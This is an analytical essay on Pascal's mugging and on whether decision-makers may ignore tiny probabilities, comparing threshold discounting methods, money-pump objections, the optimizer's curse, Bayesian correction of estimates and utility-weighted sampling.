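Smith was trying to solve the Pasadena game, which uses the same coin tosses as the St. Petersburg game but has different payoffs. If the first head comes on toss n, the player wins 2^n/n units when n is odd and loses 2^n/n when n is even. The outcomes contribute 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on to the expectation. In that order they add up to about 0.69, but reordering the terms can make them add up to any number. If the player ignores outcomes whose probability is below some threshold, only finitely many terms remain, and their order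 no longer matters.

Smith's argument for ignoring them runs as follows:

1. Any norm for a practical activity has a tolerance, which is a range within which departures from the norm do not matter.
2. Decision theory gives norms for a practical activity.
3. So decision theory must have a tolerance.
4. Therefore, for any lottery in any decision problem, there is some ε > 0 such that the agent can decide fully rationally without considering outcomes of probability less than ε.

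A builder's plan might call for a board 10.5 cm wide, give or take 2 mm. Smith's point is that beyond a certain point more accuracy doesn't make the building any better, not that perfect accuracy is impossible. Rethink Priorities' post *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* raises the worry that this argument begs the question. The plan can allow 2 mm because the fixings may hold equally well anywhere in that range. Critics of rounding down deny that small probabilities are like this, because they think that ignoring them leads to worse decisions. In the standard mugging, an error of only 10^-16 in the probability changes the expected utility by 100 units, which is a large error, and Smith's premises do not settle whether the tolerance should apply to the probability or to the expected utility.

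Smith's conclusion is also weaker than it looks, because the threshold ε may differ from one lottery to the next. If a lottery has finitely many outcomes, ε can be smaller than the probability of the least likely one, and then the agent ignores nothing. Kosonen notes that Smith's kind of discounting might therefore not apply to finite lotteries. Unlike the Pasadena game, which has infinitely many outcomes, the standard mugging has only two, so an agent that wants to be sure of refusing the mugger needs to fix its threshold before it hears the offer.

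Monton derives his threshold from the $50 he would pay to play the St. Petersburg game, assuming that every dollar is worth the same to him. Each possible outcome adds $1 to the game's expected value, so valuing the game at $50 means counting the first fifty outcomes and ignoring the rest. His threshold must therefore lie between the probability of the fiftieth outcome, 1/2^50 (about one in 1.1 quadrillion), and that of the fifty-first, 1/2^51 (about one in 2.3 quadrillion). By the same method, someone with a threshold of 10^-30 would value the game at $99. Monton would refuse in the standard mugging, where his credence is 10^-16, but he would pay a mugger who raised it to 10^-15.

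### Three ways to ignore an outcome

An agent cannot just delete an unlikely outcome, because the remaining probabilities would no longer add up to 1. Kosonen compares several ways to handle this, and three matter most here. As an example, we can use a lottery that gives a utility of 0 with a probability of 40%, 10 with 59% and 1,000 with 1%, and set the threshold at 2% to keep the arithmetic simple. The lottery's ordinary expected utility is 15.9, and 10 of that comes from the 1% chance.

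- **Naive discounting** removes every outcome whose own probability is below the threshold, then scales up the others until they add up to 1.
- **Stochastic discounting** works upwards through the possible gains. It multiplies the smallest gain by the probability of getting at least that much, then adds each further increase multiplied by the probability of getting at least the higher amount. It stops when that probability falls below the threshold, and treats losses in the same way.
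- **Tail discounting** lines up the outcomes from worst to best, cuts the threshold probability off each end, and scales up what is left.

| Method | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| No discounting | (0.59 × 10) + (0.01 × 1,000) | 15.9 |
| Naive | (0.59 ÷ 0.99) × 10 | 5.96 |
| Stochastic | 0.60 × 10 | 6.00 |
| Tail | (0.58 ÷ 0.96) × 10 | 6.04 |

Stochastic discounting in effect treats the prize of 1,000 as another prize of 10. Tail discounting removes the 1% chance of 1,000, one percentage point from the chance of 10, and two percentage points from the chance of 0. An agent that uses any of the three methods will refuse the mugger's offer in the standard mugging, but some of the objections below affect the methods differently.

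### Ignoring chances that the agent knows

Rethink Priorities distinguishes two defences of rounding down, one of which is decision-theoretic and applies even to known chances, such as that of a run of heads. Monton's main reason for rounding down is that people live only once, so they have good reason to avoid acts that will probably make their lives go badly. Suppose act A gives a 0.1% chance of gaining a million units of utility and a 99.9% chance of losing 10, while act B gives 990 for certain. A's expected utility is 990.01, slightly higher than B's. Someone who could choose A millions of times would come out ahead, but a person who can choose it only once will almost certainly lose 10.

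This example supports caution more than rounding down. The chance of winning is 1 in 1,000, which is ten times Buffon's threshold, so he would not round it down to zero. An agent could also choose B out of risk aversion, giving extra weight to bad outcomes without ignoring any outcome.

Small known chances weaken one common argument for maximising expected utility, that it almost certainly pays off in the long run. Kosonen imagines that Satan offers Pascal a coin toss every fifty years. Heads would bring humanity bliss, and tails would bring everyone on Earth fifty years of agony. Even if Pascal and his descendants accept all 20 million offers, the chance of the coin ever landing heads is one in a googolplex. The prize is so large that accepting maximises expected utility every time, yet the almost certain result is a billion years of agony.

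Rethink Priorities compares the threshold to a significance level in statistics. A researcher who rejects hypotheses at the 5% level knows the rule will sometimes reject a true one, but accepts this because the rule is usually right. Likewise, an agent with a threshold accepts that it will miss some good outcomes.

### Evidence with limited resolution

Rethink Priorities defends rounding on epistemic grounds, arguing that evidence about probabilities has a limited resolution, like a ruler marked only in centimetres. Weather forecasters may be able to tell a 10% chance of rain from a 30% chance, but perhaps not 11% from 12%. If the evidence shows only that a probability is within ε of p, the agent may treat it as p. It may treat 0.50001 as 0.5 and, for the same reason, 0.00001 as 0. This defence covers only small credences that reflect doubt about what the world is like.

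Monton calls very small credences "amorphous". Suppose a mugger promises a billion dollars in return for a wallet that contains $1, and his victim's credence that he will pay is one in a billion. A second mugger might offer two billion dollars to anyone who has kept their wallet, and if the probability of that is above one in two billion, keeping the wallet is better. Nobody can reliably distinguish probabilities this small, and there are countless similar possibilities. Hájek and Jackson point out that a mugger need not speak, since any stranger in a stadium might repay a wallet many times over. Monton concludes that it is best to ignore all these remote possibilities.

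The epistemic defence suits a finite agent better than an ideal one. Rethink Priorities cites Hájek's (2014) distinction between the norms of ideal rationality and what actual agents can be held responsible for. An agent that cannot form a precise credence is hard to blame for not acting on one.

However, limited resolution isn't by itself a reason to choose zero over other small numbers. If the evidence allows any credence in the mugger's promise from 0 to 10^-15, the expected value of paying in the standard mugging could be anything from −1 to 999. Monton chooses zero on the grounds that people should prefer life-changing decisions that wouldn't change if their probabilities were adjusted slightly. An agent that dislikes acting on unknown probabilities has a similar reason to choose zero. Rethink Priorities also considers correcting the estimate towards a prior, and using a range of credences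 from which the agent picks one to act on. An agent might pick zero without believing it, as a physicist assumes a frictionless plane. But the agent may always be able to think of some model in which the probability is zero, which would let it ignore any possibility it liked.

### How finely to divide the outcomes

The risk of an accident on a drive to the shops might be 1 in 100,000. The driver can divide this into the risk of an accident in the first inch, the second inch and so on, so that each risk is below the threshold. Naive discounting then gives the driver no reason to wear a seat belt. A defender of the epistemic version can reply that the evidence is about whole journeys and is good enough to act on.

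Kosonen considers a more general reply, which counts two outcomes as different only if the agent prefers one to the other. Equally bad accidents in different inches then count as one outcome. But naive discounting still fails in a raffle with 20,000 tickets if every ticket wins a slightly different prize. Each prize has a probability of 1 in 20,000, so an agent with Buffon's threshold would ignore all of them. The agent could lower its threshold, but this would not help with an ideally sharp dart if every point on the board has a different value and zero probability of being hit.

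Stochastic and tail discounting avoid this problem because they add up the probabilities of similar outcomes. The probability of winning at least the median prize in the raffle is about one half, however many prizes there are.

### Dominated acts

One act dominates another if its outcome is at least as good in every possible state of the world and better in at least one. Suppose an agent can choose between two missiles, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of stopping an asteroid. The agent will also receive a billion dollars, but only if it chooses the first missile and that missile works. Choosing the first missile dominates choosing the second, but an agent that has rounded the chance of success down to zero is indifferent between them.

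Monton replies by adding a rule against choosing dominated acts. Another option is to use the small probabilities only to break ties between acts that are otherwise equal. Kosonen shows that this tiebreaker is not enough for naive discounting. In her example, a machine picks a number from 1 to 100, and the discounting threshold is 3%.

| Number | 1–49 | 50 | 51 | 52–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pays | 10 | 10 | 100 | 0 |
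| B pays | 10 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

B dominates A, since it pays more on 50 and the same on every other number. But A has a 1% chance of paying 100 and B has a 2% chance, and the agent ignores both chances. A is then worth about 5.05 and B exactly 5, so there is no tie to break and the agent chooses A. Stochastic discounting values both at 5.1, and the tiebreaker then correctly favours B. Tail discounting gives the same result.

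A harder case for the added rule is a choice between two free missile launchers, one with a one-in-a-billion chance of success and the other with half that chance. The stronger launcher may not dominate the weaker one state by state, because the weaker one might hit when the stronger one misses, so the agent has to compare the two probabilities to choose correctly. Rethink Priorities asks why an agent that can use those probabilities to choose between launchers should ignore them when deciding whether to fire at all. It answers that rounding down is a temporary assumption, which the agent can drop when it needs to compare two small probabilities. This is reasonable, but it relies heavily on the agent's judgement about when to drop the assumption.

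### Where to put the threshold

Buffon's threshold is about 200 billion times Monton's. Monton accepts that the threshold is subjective, though he thinks each person should use the same one in every decision. Kosonen finds this reasonable for a person's own preferences but less so in ethics, where the question is which prospects are better. Hájek is sceptical of working backwards from intuitions about particular cases, as Monton does from his $50 valuation of a game. An intuition about one game can set a threshold, but it gives no reason to apply the same threshold to asteroid risks.

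It is also unclear why there should be any threshold. An agent prefers a 50% chance of success to a 49% chance of the same success, and a 1 in 100,000 chance to a 1 in 200,000 chance, but below the threshold this preference disappears or only breaks ties. One reply is that the laws of physics also seem to change at very small scales. Rethink Priorities points out that there are good physical explanations for this, but nobody has explained why the norms of decision-making should change at one in two quadrillion.

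Kosonen shows how a trader could exploit this sudden change. Suppose an agent's chance of a wonderful outcome is just below its threshold, and a trader offers to raise that chance to exactly the threshold for a fee. The agent treats the chance as worthless below the threshold and valuable at it, so it will pay the same fee however small the increase is. The trader can collect the fee while giving up almost nothing.

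On the epistemic version, the agent rounds down probabilities below the point where its evidence runs out. The norm is still to maximise expected utility, and the agent would do so below that point if it could. The cutoff remains somewhat arbitrary, since evidence rarely runs out at a single point. For example, someone who is 75% confident that a probability is above the critical value has some information about it, and Rethink Priorities doesn't claim to know whether that is enough to act on.

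### A billion missiles

The asteroid case is more troubling when many agents face the same choice. Suppose a billion people can each fire one missile, each missile has an independent one-in-a-billion chance of stopping the asteroid, and everyone's threshold is 1 in 100 million. The probability that at least one missile works is:

1 − (1 − 10^-9)^(10^9) ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 0.63

Everyone rounds their own missile's chance of stopping the asteroid down to zero, so nobody fires and the asteroid hits. Rethink Priorities takes the case from Richard Yetter Chappell and from Kosonen's later work. Suppose a missile costs 1 unit and stopping the asteroid is worth 10 billion. A missile fired alone is worth 10 units in expectation. Even if everyone else fires, one more missile is worth about 3.7 units, since there is a 37% chance that all the others will miss. Firing is therefore worth the cost for each person,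 whatever the others do.

A similar problem can arise for one agent over time. Yoaav Isaacs argued in 2016 that probabilities cannot be rationally neglected. According to Kaczmarek's *Waging War on Pascal’s Mugger*, the objection is that agents who neglect them will pass up long shots worth taking and accept arbitrarily high risks for arbitrarily small rewards. Suppose an agent with the same threshold is offered a millionth of a cent each time it presses a button that has a one-in-a-billion chance of killing it. The agent ignores the risk and presses each time. After a billion offers, it will have earned $10 if it is still alive, but there is a 63% chance that it is dead.

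Smith and Monton reply to Isaacs that an agent should evaluate relevantly similar choices together. The total risk from a billion presses is far above the threshold, so the agent should not start pressing. Kosonen considers a version of this reply for groups, in which nobody should ignore their own small chance if the total probability is above the threshold. This gives the right answer for the missiles and still allows people to refuse the mugger. All his promises depend on the same powers, so the total probability stays small however many people pay him.

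However, the reply has an odd consequence when the chances are known. If 10 quadrillion people each bet on their own fifty-three tosses, the probability that at least one wins is about 67%. By this reasoning, an agent that would refuse the bank's offer if it were alone should accept it when enough strangers are making the same bet, even though its own chance of winning and its prize have not changed.

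Evaluating choices together can also imply that an act is worse for a group even though it is better for each member. In another of Kosonen's cases, someone fires a gun into the air at a crowded celebration. Everyone enjoys a few seconds of excitement, and each person's risk of being hit is small enough to round down to zero, so firing is better for each person. But someone will probably be hit, so firing is worse overall. Kosonen concludes that anyone who rounds down must reject the principle that a prospect is better if it is better for everyone.

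The epistemic version handles the original missile case easily, since everyone knows the chances and has no reason to round them down. The right choice is less clear if the evidence shows only that a missile's chance of success is somewhere between 0 and 1 in 900 million. With the figures above, firing then has an expected benefit of between 0 and 11 units, against a loss of 1. Rethink Priorities says that this kind of case casts the most doubt on rounding down. Its best response is that the agent should act on one of the higher credences, because wasting a missile is a much less serious mistake than letting the asteroid hit.

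But the same reasoning favours paying the mugger, since an agent loses 1 unit if it pays him by mistake and 10^18 if it refuses by mistake. Rethink Priorities would distinguish the two cases by how many other remote possibilities there are. If the only one is that the missile works, the agent should fire. If terrorists might also steal the missile and steer the asteroid towards Earth, and other possibilities of about the same size favour different actions, then a mistake could be equally serious either way, and the agent may ignore them all. So whether the agent can ignore the mugger depends on whether it has thought of enough comparable possibilities that favour different actions.

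### Cycles and money pumps

Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise method of rounding down, including tail discounting, either gives verdicts much like the fanatical ones it was meant to avoid or produces cyclic preferences, in which an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Letting the threshold vary with the context still leads to one of these problems.

Two of Kosonen's examples show how such problems can arise. In the first, an agent that uses tail discounting already has a reasonable chance of getting an enormous good from a source other than the mugger, such as a 5% chance of going to heaven. If heaven is worth 10^18 units and the threshold is 2%, the agent no longer cuts off outcomes that good. Paying the mugger raises the total probability of such an outcome by 10^-16. The agent counts this increase, so it calculates that paying gains it about 103 units.

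The agent could avoid this by counting only the difference an act makes, but one version of that approach leads to a cycle of preferences. Suppose the agent compares acts two at a time and ignores any state of the world with a probability below the threshold, again 2%. A machine picks a number from 1 to 100 at random. Act A pays 1,000 on numbers 1 and 2 and nothing otherwise, B always pays 10, and C pays 1,000 on number 1 and 1 on every other number.

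- **A against B:** numbers 1 and 2 form a single state with a probability of 2%, so the agent counts it. A is worth 20 and B is worth 10, so it prefers A.
- **B against C:** the agent ignores number 1, which has a probability of 1%. It prefers 10 to 1, so it chooses B.
- **C against A:** numbers 1 and 2 are now separate states, because C pays differently on each. The agent ignores both, and prefers C's 1 to A's 0.

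Stochastic and tail discounting avoid this cycle, but Kosonen argues that an agent using either can still be money-pumped, meaning led through a sequence of trades that leaves it worse off for certain. She relies on the fact that combining gambles can push a serious risk below the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 2% and a gamble has a 50% chance of winning $1 and a 50% chance of losing $1,000,000. Any sensible agent would rather have nothing. Now suppose the agent faces this gamble only if an event with a 2% probability occurs, and otherwise wins $1. The probability of losing $1,000,000 is then only 1%, so stochastic discounting ignores it.

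| Package | If the event occurs (2%) | Otherwise (98%) | Value after discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Nothing | $1 | 0.98 |
| Risky | 50% chance of $1, 50% chance of −$1,000,000 | $1 | 0.99 |

The agent prefers the risky package, and would do so however large the possible loss was. The money pump then works like this:

1. The agent starts with the risky package. A trader says that if the event occurs, it will be able to swap the gamble for nothing, free of charge.
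2. The agent foresees that it would accept the swap, since it prefers nothing to the gamble. Keeping the risky package therefore really means getting the safe one, which it values at 0.98.
3. The trader offers to lock in the risky package for half a cent. This is worth about 0.985 to the agent, so it pays.

The agent could have kept the risky package for free by refusing both offers. Instead, it paid for the package and gave up the chance to escape the gamble.

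Evaluating similar choices together doesn't help here, because the sequence isn't made up of many similar risks. The agent could instead resolve at the start to refuse both offers and stick to that plan. But then, if the event occurred, it would have to take a 50% chance of losing a million dollars when it could choose to neither gain nor lose anything. Kosonen thinks this is unreasonable even for someone who has made a plan, especially since the loss could be any size.

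*Tiny probabilities of great value* describes a money pump for fanatical agents, so money pumps are not unique to those who round down. Suppose a fanatic owns a St. Petersburg game with a bonus of one unit added to every prize. Whatever it wins will be finite, so after playing it will pay $100 to exchange its winnings for an ordinary St. Petersburg game. It can foresee this, so it will pay $50 in advance to prevent the exchange, although it could have kept its original game for free by refusing every trade. But this money pump needs a game with infinitely many possible outcomes, while Kosonen's needs only three.

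### The mugger and the moonshot

Kaczmarek compares two offers that each cost pocket change. In Mugger, a shifty man promises to cast a spell that will save a quadrillion people in another dimension. In Moonshot, a warlord is withholding medicine that would save millions of children, and promises to release it if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days. Kaczmarek would refuse the first offer and accept the second, and thinks many people would do the same. But the two outcomes have comparable credences, so a threshold high enough to exclude the spell may also exclude the snow.

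The epistemic version does better, because people have a well-tested understanding of the weather and none of interdimensional magic. But how finely the evidence can distinguish probabilities is not quite the right test. Snow is so rare in Los Angeles that we may not be able to tell from the records whether its chance is one in a million or one in ten million. If an agent is allowed to ignore any small credence that its evidence cannot determine precisely, it might be allowed to ignore the chance of snow too.

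Kaczmarek's own test depends on how much the agent would have to change its picture of the world if the event happened. Ten heads in a row are improbable but would not change that picture, whereas a magic spell that worked would overturn the agent's understanding of the laws of nature. The first version of the test lets an agent ignore any possibility that is far enough from its picture of the world. This fails when the agent is unsure which picture is correct. Suppose an agent has built a device that will destroy the world if string theory is true and do nothing if a rival theory is true, and considers the two theories equally likely. The disaster is far from the rival theory's picture of the world, but it would clearly be wrong to switch on the device.

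Kaczmarek therefore revises the test to include probability. An event is outlandish if it happens only in models that the agent scarcely believes and that together have only a tiny share of its credence. The agent may, but need not, ignore outlandish events. This separates Mugger from Moonshot and limits what a mugger can achieve by making larger promises. A mugger who starts with a believable story will eventually have to promise more than any person could realistically deliver, and the agent may then ignore the offer. But the revised test needs its own threshold for how small a share of credence counts as tiny.

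A related proposal, which *Tiny probabilities of great value* calls knowledge-based discounting, uses no probability threshold. The agent first rules out whatever it knows to be false, then maximises expected utility. If it knows that the mugger is lying, it can ignore his promise, whatever credence it would otherwise have given that promise. The difficulty is then to determine what the agent knows, and in particular whether anyone can know in advance that a fair coin will not land heads fifty-three times in a row.

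On Kaczmarek's test, the agent cannot ignore the bank's offer, because fifty-three heads in a row are very unlikely but possible in a model that the agent fully accepts. The agent has to consider the offer's expected utility, and if its utilities are unbounded, it will stake its 1 unit.

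## Error in estimates of small probabilities and large payoffs

The expected utility of 99 in the standard mugging depends on a credence of exactly 10^-16. A finite agent would reach that number by quick, fallible reasoning, and might just as easily have reached 10^-14 or 10^-19. Paying would then seem to have an expected utility of 9,999 or -0.9, respectively. In *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, Muehlhauser defines an option's "true" expected value as the one an agent would calculate with unlimited time, money and computing power. A finite agent's estimate is that value plus an error.

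### Choosing the highest estimate

Errors that are as likely to be too high as too low do not cancel out once the agent uses its estimates to choose. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that an agent that picks the option with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if each estimate is unbiased. Suppose three options are all worth 0, and each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so the agent expects 0.85 on average and gets 0. With 30 options the average disappointment is about 2, and with 1,000 it is about 3.2.

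The disappointment shrinks as the true values move apart, because the best option then usually has the highest estimate too. The original article understated the disappointment that remains, and Smith and Winkler (2007) published a correction. If the true values are 1 apart, the agent picks the best option 73% of the time and its average disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 originally reported. If they are 3 apart, the figures are 98% and 0.07.

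The curse can also make the agent choose badly. One commenter on Muehlhauser's article imagines ten boxes of gold coins, each labeled with an estimate of its contents. The first box is labeled 50, and its label is very reliable. The other nine labels are unreliable, and the highest is 60, but all nine boxes hold 45 coins. An agent that goes by the labels alone takes the box marked 60 and ends up with five fewer coins than if it had taken the first box.

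Long shots are like the unreliable boxes, because their estimates have the largest errors. If an agent considers 1,000 worthless schemes and its errors have a standard deviation of 100 units, the best scheme will seem to be worth about 320, so the agent will prefer it to a sure gain of 200. An agent that keeps thinking of new hypotheses about vast payoffs has the same problem, because it acts on the hypothesis with the largest estimate so far. Selection also matters when a lone mugger offers only one deal. If all such deals lose 1 unit and the agent accepts only those with an estimate above 0, it has overestimated every deal it accepts.

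This can happen even when the agent writes no numbers down. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) finds that a donor's informal comparison of charities also involves uncertainty, possible bias and something like optimisation.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to correct the estimates with Bayes' theorem, using a prior over the options' true values and a model of how accurate the estimates are. The agent then picks the option with the highest corrected value. This removes the expected disappointment because each corrected value is already what the agent should expect given the estimates, and the choice depends only on those estimates. If all the options have the same prior and equally large errors, the correction lowers the agent's expectations but doesn't change the ranking. The ranking can change when some estimates are less accurate than others, as with the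 boxes.

Hierarchical Bayesian analysis sets the prior partly by using the options themselves to help estimate how widely true values vary. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post that looks back at Smith and Winkler's article, notes that the article used this method, as did a similar paper a year later. The method works well for a large batch of similar investments, but nobody has a batch of magical promises with known results from which to estimate a prior.

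### Correcting an estimate towards a prior

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, applied this kind of correction to Pascal's mugging in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He begins with the example that a restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars is surely a better bet than one with three reviews averaging 5. The beer-rating site BeerAdvocate handled such cases by giving every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average of 3.66. Under that formula, the restaurant with three reviews scores 3.97 and the one with 200 scores 4.70.

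For the value of an act, Karnofsky uses a normal prior with mean m and standard deviation t, and an estimate X whose error is normal with standard deviation s. The corrected estimate is an average of m and X, each weighted by the inverse of its variance (the square of its standard deviation):

corrected estimate = (m/t² + X/s²) / (1/t² + 1/s²)

If m is 0 and t is 1, this simplifies to X/(1 + s²). An estimate of 10 with an error of 0.1 becomes 9.9, so the agent can take it almost literally. With an error of 1 it becomes 5, and with an error of 10 it becomes about 0.1.

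In a mugging, the error grows with the claim. Karnofsky supposes that an estimate of X is so rough that the right answer could easily be 0 or 2X, and sets s equal to X. The corrected estimate is then:

X / (1 + X²)

A claim of 0.1 gives a corrected estimate of 0.099, and a claim of 1 gives 0.5, which is the maximum. Above 1, the estimate falls as the claim grows. A claim of 10 gives 0.099 again, and a claim of 10^18 gives 10^-18, so the agent refuses to give up 1 unit for it. If the prior mean is not 0, the corrected estimate still approaches the prior mean as the claim grows.

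Karnofsky contrasts this with an ad hoc discount. An agent that allows a 99.99% chance that the claim is completely wrong still values the act at 0.0001X, which grows without limit as X grows. He also puts more weight on conclusions that several unrelated lines of analysis support, because averaging independent estimates reduces the error. In the mugging, though, the agent would need about 10^18 independent estimates, each as rough as the first, for paying to be worth 1 unit.

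The result depends on the shape of the prior as well as the size of the error. An estimate of X with a standard deviation of X is weak evidence, since it is only about 1.65 times as probable if the true value is X as if it is 0. The prior therefore almost entirely determines the final estimate, and a normal prior gives large values extremely low probabilities. With a standard deviation of 1, it gives a value of 40 or more a probability of about 4 × 10^-350. For a value of 10^18 or more, the exponent has 36 digits. Ordinary experience does not support probabilities this low. Most of what a person does in a week matters little, but rescuing a drowning child does far more than forty times as much good as usual.

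A heavy-tailed prior, under which the probability of extreme values falls slowly, can remove the protection. For simplicity, suppose an act is worth either X or nothing. The table compares the corrected estimates under Karnofsky's normal prior with those of an agent whose prior credence that the act is worth X is 1/X or 1/√X. The error equals X throughout.

| Claimed value X | Normal prior | Prior credence of 1/X | Prior credence of 1/√X |
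|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.099 | 1.55 | 4.3 |
| 10^4 | 10^-4 | 1.65 | 164 |
| 10^18 | 10^-18 | 1.65 | 1.65 × 10^9 |

As with the leverage penalty, larger promises stop helping the mugger only if the prior credence in a payoff of X falls at least as fast as 1/X. An agent with a prior credence of 10^-16 in a payoff of 10^18 gets a corrected estimate of about 165, so it pays the mugger.

The philosopher Toby Ord made a related objection in the comments on Karnofsky's post. He agreed that agents should correct their estimates towards a prior, but said that the right distribution for a mugging is not log-normal, the other shape that Karnofsky allows. (A quantity is log-normal if its logarithm is normal.) Ord added that even the cost-effectiveness of health programmes is not log-normal at the top end, because some programmes save nearly as much money as they cost, or more.

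Another commenter, David Barry, showed how much the width of the prior affects the implied cost per life saved at a typical charity. He assumed that an estimate of $100 per life saved was better than about 95% of charities achieve. A typical charity then spends about $4,500 per life if the middle 95% of charities span four orders of magnitude in cost-effectiveness, but about $260 if they span only one. Karnofsky doubts that anyone can write down the right prior for charity, and relies partly on intuition. That may be reasonable for a donor with long experience of charities, but there is no record of intuition succeeding with payoffs of 10^18.

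### Mistakes in the calculation

Uncertainty about a small probability often raises an agent's overall estimate of it. Suppose an agent finds 10^-14, 10^-16 and 10^-18 equally plausible as its credence in the mugger's promise. Their average is about 3.4 × 10^-15, or 34 times the middle figure, because 10^-14 makes up almost the whole sum.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, apply this kind of reasoning to scientific estimates of catastrophic risk. A report that puts the probability of a disaster at one in a billion gives the probability only on the assumption that its own argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A is the proposition that the argument is sound, then:

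P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose an argument puts the probability of a disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed. If it is flawed, the probability of disaster is one in a thousand. The possibility of a flaw then contributes one in a million to the overall probability, which is about a thousand times the reported figure.

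The effect is much larger for a computed probability of 10^-16. In the table, the chance of a mistake stays at one in a thousand, while the probability of the event given a mistake varies.

| Probability of the event if the calculation is wrong | Overall probability |
|---|---|
| 10^-3 | 10^-6 |
| 10^-9 | 10^-12 |
| 10^-13 | 2 × 10^-16 |
| 0 | 0.999 × 10^-16 |

The computed figure barely matters unless the event would be extraordinarily improbable even if the calculation were wrong. The bottom row shows that doubt about the calculation can also lower the probability, but only by 0.1%. Ord and colleagues acknowledge that in general an error could make an estimate too high or too low, but argue that when the computed probability is tiny, almost any other value would be higher. When it is very close to 1, doubt about the argument would lower the estimate.

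One in a thousand is not a pessimistic estimate of the chance of a mistake. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would face retraction if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Hospital studies suggest that 1–2% of drug administrations involve a dosing error. Ord and colleagues distinguish between errors in the calculation, the model and the underlying theory. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics but left the contribution of lithium-7 out of their model, so the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was wrong because the underlying theory did not include radioactivity, which nobody yet knew about.

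The paper's main test case is particle colliders. A safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider put the risk of producing dangerous "strange matter" below 2 × 10^-9 per year, using an argument of about 30 steps. Even if each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of containing one. The collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom found a flaw in its safety case. The Earth's survival was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed, because people could only observe a planet that had survived. Their corrected analysis still put the risk below 10^-12 per year.

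*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10^-40 for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider. An agent that thinks the argument for this figure has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing could adopt the figure only if it gave disaster a probability below about 10^-37 given that the argument fails.

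Independent arguments reduce the risk of error because all of them would have to fail. If three such arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of failure, the chance that none is sound is one in a billion, which is still ten million times as large as 10^-16. Tiny probabilities are easier to trust when people understand the mechanism well. Ord and colleagues repeat Yudkowsky's observation that running a lottery requires correctly predicting probabilities below one in a million.

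This makes the mugger's offer harder to refuse. Suppose Pascal uses his understanding of physics to calculate a probability of 10^-16 that the mugger will keep his promise. He also thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that this understanding is badly wrong, in which case the probability would be one in a billion. His overall credence is then 10^-12, and the expected return on his 1 unit rises from 100 to a million.

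Ord and colleagues consider the worry that their method would forbid even dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that this will not destroy the world. They reply that not dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the expected losses balance. Pascal cannot give the same reply, because the mugger's offer makes the expected payoffs of paying and refusing unequal.

The same reasoning weakens Karnofsky's correction. His normal prior makes a promise of 10^18 nearly worthless, but the agent should have some doubt about whether the prior is normal. If it gives a one-in-a-thousand chance to the prior in the last column of the earlier table, its corrected estimate is about 1.65 million units. Karnofsky objected that *Probing the Improbable* allows for error with a simple percentage, and Ord answered that the paper's method is consistent with Bayesian probability but does not assume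 a normal or log-normal prior. Ord's answer seems right for the mugging. Karnofsky's correction works well when the agent has good reason to think that large values are very rare, but the formula assumes this without giving evidence for it.

### Imagining outcomes one at a time

An agent might estimate the value of an act by imagining a few possible outcomes and averaging their utilities, without calculating with probabilities. If it imagines outcomes in proportion to their probability, it will need about 10^16 samples to get one in which the mugger keeps his promise. At ten samples a second, that would take more than 30 million years. An agent that draws 1,000 samples will almost always value the deal at −1 and refuse. If one of those samples shows the mugger keeping his promise, it will value the deal at about 10^15. Its estimates average 99, the deal's expected utility, but no single estimate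 is close to that. In practice, the agent rounds small probabilities down to zero without having chosen a threshold.

In *Over-Representation of Extreme Events in Decision Making*, Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu (2018) ask how an agent that can sample only a few possible outcomes should choose them. Their example is Russian roulette, with a utility of 1 for survival and −10^9 for death. An agent that samples outcomes in proportion to their probability needs 51 samples to refuse the game at least 99.99% of the time. If an equally bad outcome has a one-in-a-million probability, the agent needs almost 700,000 samples for an even chance of sampling it even once.

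Their solution comes from importance sampling, a statistical method that draws some outcomes more often than they would occur and then gives them less weight in the average. With more than a few samples, most of the error in the estimate comes from its variance. The variance is smallest if the agent samples each outcome in proportion to its probability times the distance between its utility and the act's expected utility. The agent does not know the expected utility in advance, so Lieder and colleagues substitute a reference point, such as the average of past outcomes or simply zero. With zero, the rule for the chance of imagining an outcome o is:

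q(o) ∝ p(o) × |u(o)|

The agent then divides each sampled utility u by its absolute value |u|, which gives +1 for a gain and −1 for a loss. It adds these values and divides the total by the sum of 1/|u| over the samples. With this method, called utility-weighted sampling, the agent needs only one sample to refuse Russian roulette at least 99.99% of the time.

In the standard mugging, probability times size is about 100 if the mugger keeps his promise and about 1 if he breaks it, so the agent imagines him keeping it in about 100 of every 101 samples. A typical run of 101 samples gives a total of 100 − 1 = 99 and a divisor of almost exactly 1, so the estimate is 99, which is correct. With only ten samples, the agent will usually imagine him keeping his promise every time and value the deal at 10^18. Either way, the agent accepts the deal, which maximises expected utility. Utility-weighted sampling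 therefore lets an agent with little time reach the fanatical choice quickly.

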